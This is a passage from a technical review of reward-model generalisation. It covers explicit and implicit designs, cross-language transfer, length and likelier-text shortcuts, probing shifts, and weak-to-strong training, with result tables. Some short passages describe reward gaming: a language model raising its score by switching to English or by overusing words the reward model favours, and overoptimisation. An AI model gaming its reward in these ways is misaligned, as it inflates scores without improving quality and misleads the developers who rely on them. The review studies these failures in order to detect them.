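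Length and compliance are nonetheless a bigger problem for interpreting a transfer result, because they vary in almost any collection of chat responses, as does perplexity (a measure of how predictable a language model finds a text). The set of 21 response writers is specific to PRISM.

### Two designs and two kinds of shift

Which shortcuts a shift exposes also depends on how the reward model computes its score. In the usual design, a final layer reads the score from the *hidden representation*, the list of numbers in which the language model encodes the prompt and response. This is an *explicit* reward model. An *implicit* one has no such layer and derives the score from the language model's own probabilities:

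r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before training, and β is a positive constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on human comparisons, produces a reward model of this type as a by-product.

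Explicit and implicit reward models can use the same language model, data and training formula, yet they generalise differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found them about equally accurate on data like their training data. On new data, the explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

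Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the exact words of a response. Suppose a model is trained to prefer the answer "yes" to "no" and then tested on whether it ranks "certainly" above "nope". In the simplest case, each answer is one token (a word or piece of a word) and the model's hidden representations stay fixed during training. Training an implicit model then raises the language model's raw score for "yes" and lowers the one for "no", but leaves the scores for "certainly" and "nope" unchanged. The probabilities of these two answers may still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but both change by the same factor. The implicit reward depends only on that factor, so the two answers stay tied. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit model's accuracy on unseen answers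 stays at 50% however long it trains.

An explicit model can do better. Under the same assumption of fixed representations, one training step changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is a hidden representation and the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score of "certainly" rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of "yes" than with that of "no". Language models tend to represent words with similar meanings similarly, so what the model learned about "yes" can carry over.

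With longer answers, an implicit model may even learn the opposite of what its trainers want. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so raising the probability of one can lower that of its synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained both designs to prefer agreement with a series of statements to disagreement, using a few fixed phrasings, and then tested them on paraphrases. Both were perfect on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Training could change all the parameters, including those that produce the hidden representations.

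The comparison is less one-sided on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in both designs, first on general chat (the UltraFeedback data set) and then on mathematics (RewardMATH).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
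| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the explicit models were 6 points better on paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, while the implicit ones were 10 points better on mathematics and code. A developer who ran only one of these tests would choose whichever design did better on it. Razin and colleagues can explain the first result, since paraphrase and translation replace the words that an implicit model depends on, but they leave open why the implicit models did better on new subjects.

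The explicit models scored 98.8% on a second mathematics benchmark, the strongest transfer result in the table. A model would achieve this if it had learned either to recognise correct mathematics or to recognise some feature of correct solutions common to both benchmarks, such as the way their authors set them out. The near-chance result on chat and code does little to show which the models learned, because a model can be good at judging mathematics but not conversation.

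### Which correlates does the shift leave intact?

All these cases suggest that how to read a transfer result depends on which correlates in the training data still accompany the better response in the new data. For a simple correlate such as length, one can check by counting. In the data that Li and colleagues used, the better answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and only 31.5% of POVID pairs. If the test pairs are similar, a reward model that learned only to prefer longer answers from RLHF-V would score about 60% on VLFeedback and 32% on POVID.

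The actual model trained on RLHF-V scored 67.5% on VLFeedback and 75.0% on POVID. It beat the length rule by less than 8 points on VLFeedback, which is weak evidence against a length shortcut. The POVID result is strong evidence, because a model that relied mainly on length would have ranked most of those pairs wrongly.

Neither result rules out other correlates in the text. When Li and colleagues balanced their test sets for length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy on data like their training data, so they must also have been using something other than length. Researchers can count only the features they think of. To cover the rest, they can replace the length rule with a text-only model trained on the same data. Its accuracy on the new pairs shows how accurate a reward model could be without using the picture.

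## Transfer across languages

Developers want reward models that work across languages partly because people have judged many responses in English but few in most other languages, and collecting more judgements is expensive. If a reward model trained on English judgements also works in Turkish, developers don't need to collect Turkish ones.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea in an early study from 2024. Besides measuring accuracy, they used each reward model to improve a language model that wrote in a different language, and checked whether its output got better. Their results therefore bear on both senses of "tracks": ranking typical responses correctly, and scoring responses accurately when those responses are optimized for high scores.

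### Improving a model with a foreign reward model

Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of individual summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on human comparisons of responses in open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. For each task, they trained one reward model per language and applied it to language models writing in every language. They used best-of-n sampling with n = 64 for both tasks. They also tried reinforcement learning, but it worked only for summarization. Judges compared the optimised output with the original language model's output, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

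Human judges of the English and Spanish summaries preferred the optimised ones in 52% to 69% of comparisons under best-of-n and 59% to 66% under reinforcement learning, across reward models from all six languages. The paper's headline figure, a preference of more than 70%, comes from dialogue. People preferred English responses picked by the Spanish reward model 71.4% of the time, in a sample of 100 comparisons with a margin of error of about 9 points. They preferred Spanish responses picked by the English reward model only 52.0% of the time, which is close to chance, although PaLM 2, a Google language model also used as a judge, chose them 65.0% of the time.

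Wu and colleagues conclude that reward signals are "generalizable and robust to input distribution changes". The results support the claim that these signals are useful across languages. But they could also be useful if they tracked a correlate of the intended property that people like in both languages, and the rest of the paper gives some reason to suspect this.

### Accuracy and benefit

The next table compares two reward models for summaries, one trained in English and one trained in the language of the summaries. Accuracy is the share of summaries that a reward model correctly labels good or bad. The win rates are for best-of-n, with PaLM 2 as the judge.

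| Language of the summaries | Accuracy, English reward model | Accuracy, same-language reward model | Win rate, English reward model | Win rate, same-language reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 62.2% | 71.0% | 56.4% | 52.3% |
| Spanish | 67.9% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| Russian | 66.3% | 65.7% | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Turkish | 66.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Vietnamese | 70.8% | 71.3% | 63.1% | 58.0% |

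The English reward model was less accurate in four of the five languages, by almost 9 points in German, yet it led to better summaries in all five. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy would usually have picked the one that led to worse summaries.

Wu and colleagues ranked the reward models for each language by accuracy and by benefit, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.1, so the two rankings put about 55% of pairs of reward models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the labels may partly explain this weak correlation. Two people agree on which English summary is better only 63% of the time, so small differences in accuracy may mean little.

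Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar with stronger models in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained one language model by reinforcement learning against each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting models on multilingual questions that depend on regional or cultural knowledge. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark by Gureja and colleagues, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' scores. Accuracy on a new benchmark of cultural appropriateness explained more than 60%. The new benchmark had an advantage because the final questions were also about culture, but the translated benchmark would still have given a developer little help in choosing a reward model for this purpose.

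### The length rule

For dialogue, Wu and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that uses only response length. The rule always picks the longer response, or always the shorter one, whichever works better on the training data. The table gives ranking accuracy.

| Reward model trained on | English pairs | Spanish pairs | Russian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.4% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
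| Spanish | 65.4% | 67.8% | 77.0% |
| Russian | 56.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Length rule | 66.1% | 68.1% | 71.1% |

Five of the nine results are below those of a rule that judges responses only by length. The English reward model appears to transfer perfectly to Spanish, scoring 68.4% in both languages, but the length rule scores 68.1% on the Spanish pairs.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often the reward models chose the same response as the length rule, because similar accuracy doesn't prove that the models used length. The models and the rule agreed on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected if their errors were unrelated. Wu and colleagues point out that 72.6% is still far from full agreement, so the reward models must have used other features too.

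These figures allow a rough conflict test. If the reward models and the length rule are each right 68% of the time, close to their averages in the table, then agreement of 72.6% implies that the reward models were right on about 80% of the pairs the rule got right and about 43% of those it got wrong.

Noisy labels could produce much of this gap. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 80% of pairs and people mislabel one pair in five. The length rule then matches 68% of the labels. Half of the pairs where it disagrees with the labels are mislabelled, so even a perfect judge of quality would match the labels on only 50% of those pairs. The dialogue results could therefore come from a reward model that relies heavily on length, or from one that tracks quality fairly well in data where better answers tend to be longer.

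Length can't explain the summarization results. In five of the six languages, the length rule did no better on summaries than always giving the more common verdict, while most of the reward models beat both. For instance, the English reward model was 66.3% accurate on Russian summaries, compared with 55.1% for the length rule. The model had learned something other than length that carried over to Russian, though it may have been another correlate.

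### Are a foreign reward model's quirks harder to exploit?

Wu and colleagues suggest why a less accurate reward model trained in another language might lead to better output. A Spanish reward model may give higher scores to text containing certain Spanish words because of accidents in its training data. A Spanish language model optimised against it can then raise its score by using those words more often. An English reward model has accidental biases too, but they concern English words, which the Spanish language model rarely produces.

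Some of their results fit this explanation. Foreign reward models beat same-language ones less often when the judge was another reward model trained in the target language, as expected if that judge shared the same-language models' quirks. Wu and colleagues also trained reward models on machine translations of the foreign data, which should have taught them the same preferences but tied those preferences to words in the target language. These models did slightly worse than direct transfer, with an average win rate of 57.5% compared with 58.8%, though poor translation could also explain the difference.

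The most direct test measured how well word choice alone predicts a reward model's scores. For each reward model, Wu and colleagues fitted a bag-of-words formula, which predicts a summary's score by adding up a weight for each word, ignoring word order. On average, these formulas explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when a reward model scored summaries in the language it was trained on, and 63% when it scored summaries in another language.

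The difference is in the expected direction but very small, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for it. If a foreign reward model were largely free of word-level preferences, the second figure should be much lower than the first. Instead, word counts predict the scores almost as well across languages as within one. A preference for an English word may extend to its Spanish equivalent, which a multilingual model represents similarly. A high R² does not in itself indicate a shortcut, since word counts also reflect a summary's length and topic, and some words are a fair sign of quality.

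Wu and colleagues saw no overoptimisation, where further optimisation lowers true quality. Win rates had no clear relationship with KL divergence from the original language model. But their language models stayed close to the original. The largest divergence under reinforcement learning was 4.4, roughly what best-of-n sampling would produce with n at about 200. This result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under stronger optimisation.

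### English data against its translation

The experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which English-trained reward models beat Spanish-trained ones on Spanish pairs, also covered Italian, Korean and Chinese. The table shows the English-trained models' lead, in percentage points, over models trained in the target language. The first figure in each cell is for models built on Llama 3.2 3B and the second is for models built on Qwen 2.5 3B.

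| Test language | Average of four categories | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 / +2.6 | +7.2 / +2.0 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 / +3.2 | +7.6 / +6.1 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 / +4.3 | +0.2 / +2.3 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 / +2.8 | −14.0 / −11.1 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

English training did better on average in every language, but the Chinese averages combine a large loss on chat with a large gain on reasoning. The English-trained Llama model was right only 54.7% of the time on Chinese chat, barely better than guessing, but its gain on reasoning more than offset this. The reasoning category contains programming and mathematics, and a program looks much the same whatever language the question is in, so the change of language probably matters less there.

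Hong and colleagues' evidence that English is a "lingua franca" for reward modelling is weaker than it sounds, because they trained the models for other languages on machine translations of the same English data, and translation may have damaged it. The Chinese-trained Llama model scored 52.6% on Chinese reasoning, possibly because the translation system had garbled code or formulas in the training examples. In the study by Wu and colleagues, where the training data included real human ratings in each language, same-language reward models were usually more accurate.

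The advantage of English also shrank as model size increased. With 7 billion parameters, the English-trained Qwen model led by about one point in Italian, Korean and Chinese and trailed by one in Spanish. On Chinese chat it scored 55.0%, while the Spanish-trained model scored 71.5% and the Korean-trained one 73.5%. The underlying language model could evidently support much better judgements of Chinese chat, so weak Chinese can't fully explain the English-trained model's low score.

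Of the five 7-billion-parameter models, the English-trained one was the best on English chat and the worst on Spanish, Korean and Chinese chat. It was also the only one not trained on machine-translated text, and all the non-English tests were machine-translated. The other four may have adapted to the quirks of translated text. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, some of the apparent transfer from Korean to Chinese comes from familiarity with machine translation.

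### Preserving what the language model knew

A multilingual language model already encodes text from many languages in a useful way before anyone trains it to give scores. Hong and colleagues explain the success of English training by saying that it leaves this encoding intact. By this explanation, training that disturbs the encoding less should transfer better.

To measure the disturbance, they fed the same passage to a reward model in five languages and collected its last hidden representation of each version. They stacked the five lists of numbers into a matrix H and computed its singular values σ1 to σ5, which measure how strongly the rows extend in each of five perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. Their statistic is the share of the largest:

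f = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + σ3 + σ4 + σ5)

The value of f is 1 if all five representations are identical, and 0.2 if they are equally long and all perpendicular to each other. A rise in f during training means the model distinguishes less well between the languages. On this measure, the English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original language model and the Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it. The Llama models trained on languages other than English generally changed more than the Qwen ones and fell further behind the English-trained models in accuracy.

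Hong and colleagues support the other half of the argument, that the original encoding is worth preserving, by comparing the vectors that language models store for individual tokens. In two models trained mostly on English, the vectors for English tokens differ clearly in length from those for other languages. In Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the lengths are similar across languages, which suggests that these models learned all five languages reasonably well.

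This evidence is correlational, because Hong and colleagues did not deliberately preserve or damage the representations and measure the effect on accuracy. The account also leaves the failure on Chinese chat unexplained. Even if it is correct, it concerns what information about a Chinese response reaches the scoring layer. That information includes the response's length and tone as well as its content, and a scoring layer that relies on length needs a good encoding just as much as one that relies on correctness.

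### The right order with shifted scores

Ranking accuracy compares responses within one language, so it can't show whether a reward model scores everything higher in one language than in another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues looked for such differences in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026). They took the worse response from each of several hundred benchmark pairs, in 23 languages, and had four reward models score it and four language models grade it from 1 to 5.

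The same content received quite different scores depending on the language. The language models' average grades ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models gave their highest average scores to Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi and their lowest to English. They tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81).

These reward models ranked pairs well, with average accuracies between 83% and 91%. The shift matters when a developer applies a single cut-off to all languages, for example to filter out unsafe responses. On safety, one reward model was 93% accurate in English and 87% accurate in Ukrainian. With a common cut-off, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although the content was the same. One response accepted the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The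 English version scored −4.51 and failed, while the Ukrainian version scored +3.57 and passed.

A reward model could rank every pair correctly in every language and still have a different zero point in each. The training formula doesn't prevent this, because score shifts that depend only on the prompt don't affect it, and a translated prompt is a different prompt. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares responses in several languages during training, corrects for these differences before using the scores.

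It is worse if the score also depends on the language of the response when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this by translating each response into ten languages while leaving the prompt in its original language. Some reward models gave fairly consistent scores, while others favoured English. A language model trained against one that favoured English could raise its score by switching to English, and a ranking test that compares only responses in the same language would not detect the problem.

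Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain. Across languages, the average score had a correlation of 0.81 with how unpredictable the text was to the underlying language model. But uncertainty is at most part of the cause, because the language still helped predict the score after they controlled for unpredictability, and within a single language, less predictable chat responses tended to score lower.

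Translation may be another part of the explanation. Gureja and colleagues produced the non-English text with Google Translate and then had people check it, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as the work of professional translators. Only the English text was original, and machine translation might make some of the faults in bad responses less noticeable. This could help explain why the reward models scored lowest on English. It is less likely to explain the gap between Hindi and Italian, since both were translated, unless Google Translate handled one much better than the other.

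Using a different cut-off for each language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Some of the remaining variation depends on the combination of response and language, so translation changed the reward models' scores for some responses more than for others.

### When the right answer depends on the language

Wu and colleagues assume that a good answer stays good in translation, but they expect this assumption to fail on questions that depend on culture. Advice on how to greet a colleague's parents may be right in Spain and wrong in Korea. If the correct label changes with the language, a reward model that consistently applies its English standard will misjudge the answer.

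Translated benchmarks contain few such cases, partly by design. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts that rely on concepts specific to English or are hard to translate. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier for a reward model that has learned only English speakers' preferences.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark covering ten cultures, in which reward models must pick the one appropriate answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. In Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, GPT-4o and a smaller model, RRM-7B, scored almost the same on the translated benchmark (80.3% and 79.9%), but they scored 72.3% and 40.9% on the cultural benchmark.

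Zhang and colleagues then made controlled changes to the answers to see what affected the scores. In one version they changed the cultural fact. In others they kept the fact but reworded the sentence, removed the name of the culture or translated the answer. The best reward models' scores changed a lot when the fact changed and only a little otherwise. The weaker models showed the opposite pattern. The experiment was small, with 100 examples for each of three cultures, but it shows what the scores depend on more directly than accuracy can.

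Better writing may sometimes have revealed the right answer in the benchmark, because leading language models wrote the appropriate answers, while a mixed group of 24 strong and weak models wrote the inappropriate ones. *CRISP* (2026) used reward models to pick the best of several answers about social norms and found that small models trained on cultural comparisons did better than larger general-purpose ones.

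### What translation keeps and what it changes

Machine translation replaces nearly every word of a response but keeps most of its other features, including its relative length, headings and lists, confident tone and order of points.

A cross-language test needs translations faithful enough for the original labels to hold. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between translated responses. After corrections that included changing some labels, the speakers' choices matched the English labels 94% to 98% of the time. But a translation faithful enough to preserve the label will also preserve most of the features that correlate with it. In an experiment by Fein and colleagues on mathematics problems, one recent reward model preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the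 time when it was padded. Translation would leave the padding in place, and a test with only concise answers would not reveal the bias in any language.

Translation disrupts whatever depends on exact words. On M-RewardBench, language models prompted to choose the better response lost an average of 3% in accuracy compared with English, while explicit and implicit reward models each lost more than 8%. Among the ten best models, the average loss was 6.2 points on chat and 2.3 on reasoning, and two models lost about 20 points on chat. Gureja and colleagues also found that a better translation system raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so translation quality accounts for a small part of the loss. The rest could come from a weaker command of the other languages or from shortcuts tied to English words.

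*CroCo* (2026) reports that two recent models, a reward model with 8 billion parameters and a general language model, outperform those in the original study. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge responses in 72 languages and got the best results to date on multilingual benchmarks, ahead of a model up to nine times its size. These gains show that newer models understand the languages better, but a model that understands more languages can also apply a shortcut in more of them.

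An implicit reward model's rankings can depend heavily on wording. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Llama 3 trained on English comparisons to rank responses in Spanish, Russian, German and French. Given the prompt in English and the response in the foreign language, the model agreed with GPT-4o on 61% to 69% of pairs. When Yang and colleagues first translated the response into English, agreement fell to between 46% and 48%, no better than chance. The comparison favours the untranslated condition, because they had selected the pairs using its scores. Still, translation had evidently removed most of what this reward model relied on.

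Good accuracy in a new language is therefore evidence that a reward model doesn't rely on shortcuts tied to English spelling or stock English phrases. It is weaker evidence against preferences based on word meaning, because a multilingual model can carry these across languages, as the bag-of-words result suggests. It is almost no evidence against reliance on length or tone.

Length also continued to matter when Yang and colleagues used their reward model for training, even though they subtracted a length penalty from the score and tuned it so that the winning and losing responses were about equally long. After two rounds of training, the win rate on a multilingual benchmark had risen by 12.7 points, but the length-adjusted win rate had risen by only 6.0.

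Using original text instead of translations doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Wu and colleagues used dialogue data collected separately in English, Spanish and Russian, with different prompts and responses in each language. The length rule was right 66%, 68% and 71% of the time, respectively, because people's preferences correlated with length in all three languages.

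## Transfer across tasks and levels of difficulty

Translating a response keeps most of its features, but changing the task can remove many of them. A reward model trained on Python programs can't use code formatting or programming vocabulary to rank answers about American history. If it still ranks them well, it seems more likely to have learned something general, such as whether a response follows the instruction.

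In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested this idea on 69 shifts, each a pair of data sets. They trained a reward model on the first data set and tested it on the second. The intended property was instruction-following. Their main experiments used Meta's language model LLaMA-30B and only about 650 training examples per reward model.

The shifts fall into eight categories. Six contain *extreme* shifts, which change the data drastically but don't target any particular mistake. They introduce a new skill, better responses, harder problems, unusual instructions, another language or text format, or a new setting for a familiar skill. The other two categories contain *probing* shifts, which test for specific mistakes, such as favouring human-like responses or relying on length. Many probing shifts are conflict tests.

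### Success on the extreme shifts

After training on Python problems, a reward model ranked answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy (elsewhere the paper gives 90%). Elicitation compares this accuracy with what the model could reach if trained on history itself, and here it was 87%. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on a version of Python with altered syntax. Training on easy Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask which figure completes a pattern, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Elicitation averaged 85% across the paper's extreme distribution shifts.

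Clymer and colleagues' figures imply that the likelier-text rule, which picks the response the original language model finds more probable, ranks roughly two thirds of the US history pairs correctly. The Python-trained model did much better, so it had learned something from judging programs that helped it judge history answers.

### Failure on the probing shifts

One test prompt contains instructions to name an animal that barks and to use no capital letters, but it also mentions that a response in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the higher score to the response in capitals. Other prompts contain instructions to give a wrong answer to a science question, and the models tended to score the right answer higher.

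Clymer and colleagues also ran probing tests on models that had done well on extreme shifts. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of models trained on the test task itself, or on a version of it without known correlates.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Likelier-text rule | Trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rewards offered for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
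| Python | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Raven's matrices | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Raven's matrices | Echoing a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The Python-trained model was right 42.4% of the time on requests for wrong answers. It should have been right nearly every time if it had learned to score instruction-following, and wrong nearly every time if it had learned to score factual correctness. The result fits neither rule, although either would explain the model's success on US history.

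The mathematics-trained model scored 45.6%, which is close to chance, so it wasn't ranking the responses by whether they obeyed. The offer of money did not make it consistently favour disobedience. The history-trained model strongly preferred helpful responses, even when the instruction asked for the opposite. The last row is a success, and it shows that a model can pass one probing test and fail another badly.

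The last column shows that the underlying language model could learn all of these distinctions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned features that correlate with instruction-following in the training data. They did not identify those features, but they investigated one candidate in detail.

### Did the models simply favour likelier text?

Across the shifts, the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the likelier-text rule's accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that the reward models agreed with the rule on 70% of the test examples but with the correct answers on only 66%.

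This agreement is too high to be coincidence. If a reward model is right 66% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the rule's, the two can agree on at most 66% of examples, and they reach that figure only if the rule is always right. They also tended to fail on the same examples within a data set.

A shortcut of preferring the likelier text would explain both the successes and the failures. A question usually has many more wrong answers than right ones, so a wrong answer is usually harder to predict. Preferring the likelier text was right on 78% of the training pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones, so a reward model could have learned this rule from either. It would then do well on most new subjects, where correct answers are still likelier, but badly on requests for wrong answers, because the requested answers are still unlikely text.

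Clymer and colleagues first considered two other explanations. One was that the examples both got wrong might be hard, but the models could learn nearly all the test tasks when trained on them directly, and this measure of ability had almost no correlation (less than 0.07) with how well they transferred. The other was that a language model might have a built-in bias toward likely text, but a reward model's scoring layer starts from random values, so reversing all the training labels would reverse the scores.

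They then tested whether reward models learn the shortcut from the training data. If so, models should rely on the shortcut more when it is more accurate on that data, and should later share more of its mistakes. The correlation between the shortcut's accuracy on the training data and how often the model made the same mistakes was only 0.2.

A second test used training data in which the likelier response was usually the worse one. If a model had learned from these data to prefer unlikely text, its accuracy should be negatively correlated with the accuracy of always choosing the likelier response. Clymer and colleagues found no visible correlation. They add that many of these data sets were narrow and offered easier cues, such as particular words that appeared in every good response, so the models may not have needed to use likelihood.

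Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, that training makes a reward model rely on features already prominent in its language model. Internet text contains many helpful, agreeable and knowledgeable writers. A reward model may learn to recognise that kind of writer without measuring how probable the text is, and it would still often choose the more probable text. This would explain why models trained on such different tasks made similar mistakes, but the researchers describe their evidence for it as weak.

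*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that score each step of a solution. They often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. The paper traces this partly to the training data, where correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in solutions that end up wrong.

### Larger models and internal signals

Clymer and colleagues compared models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Larger models transferred better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the likelier-text rule. A developer who looked only at the extreme shifts would have concluded that increasing model size was solving the problem.

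Some mistakes were easy to correct. Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task could change the results completely. Reliance on length was harder to correct. If the better response was shorter in the original training data and longer in the test data, the model kept favouring short responses even when the longer response was better in 10% of its training examples.

Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that read a language model's internal activity. The best of these, Mass Mean Shift, averages the activity for good responses and for bad ones, then scores new responses along the direction between the two averages. On the 15 hardest shifts, its average improvement over the likelier-text rule, as a share of what the models could achieve, was 12%, compared with 4% for ordinary training and a ceiling of 48%. But it was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15,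 and the direction it found often had little to do with instruction-following.

### Labels from a weaker model

More recent work uses stronger models than the 2023 LLaMA models and far more than 650 training examples. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model supplies the labels used to train a stronger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

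A teacher model with 1 billion parameters learned from the original labels for half of a data set. It then labelled the other half, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from those labels. A second 8-billion-parameter model learned from the original labels, to show how well the student might have done with them. The table gives results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested on two other data sets about helpfulness.

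| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| Large model trained on the test data set's own labels | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The student beat its teacher on all three data sets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. Le and colleagues also found that the preferred response was the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. A rule that always chose the longer response would therefore have beaten the student by several points and nearly matched the model trained on the original labels.

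Weak labels caused only a small part of the loss in accuracy. Averaged over two families of language models and six data sets, reward models trained on one data set's original labels were 5.2 points less accurate on a second data set than models trained on that second set. Training on a teacher's labels instead lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that a student often does worse than its teachers when the data change. In Le and colleagues' basic experiment, however, students matched or beat their teachers in 23 of 24 tests on new data sets.

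Low accuracy on a new data set doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut here, because the standard for judging responses may have changed. People compared the responses in Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each pair in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. The preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

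They also tested the earlier explanation for transfer from English, that training works better when it preserves what the language model already encodes. They added a penalty for moving the model's internal representations away from their original values, which raised the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations between languages because the penalty directly changed how far the representations moved. But stronger penalties gave worse results, and a student built on Qwen remained below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

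### When the prompt decides which style is better

The failures of 2023 often involved prompts that asked for something unusual. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested a milder version of this problem on 24 reward models. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task in different styles. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for a workshop with teenagers. In mathematics and programming, Zhou and Li checked that all the answers were correct, so correctness could not decide the ranking.

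In this design, a fixed preference for any style does no better than chance, because each response is the best for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time.

The highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It picked the best of the four responses 49.2% of the time. It clearly took the prompt into account, but something other than the request must have influenced some of its choices. When Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice without changing the request, the model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings in only 58% of cases.

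Larger models were more accurate here, at least among language models prompted to judge. When Zhou and Li asked models to rank all four responses, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.2% pairwise accuracy and a newer 235-billion-parameter model reached 69.8%. The larger model still did no better than the best 8-billion-parameter reward model, and it gave the same ranking under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

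These scores may understate what the models can do. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li inspected only 20% of the items by hand. They don't report how accurately people judge the items, so some of the errors may be on items where people would also disagree.

### The same subject, a different writer

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution separately. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested one on 224 new exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The model picked correct solutions more reliably than either a majority vote or a reward model that judged only the whole solution. The paper describes this as success under "a modest amount of distribution shift".

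How well a reward model transfers can depend on which model wrote the solution, even when the subject stays the same. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used a process reward model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven language models on three mathematics benchmarks. At each step, the language model wrote five possible continuations and the reward model chose one. Four of the language models wrote ordinary solutions. The other three were reasoning models, which produce long exploratory thinking before they answer.

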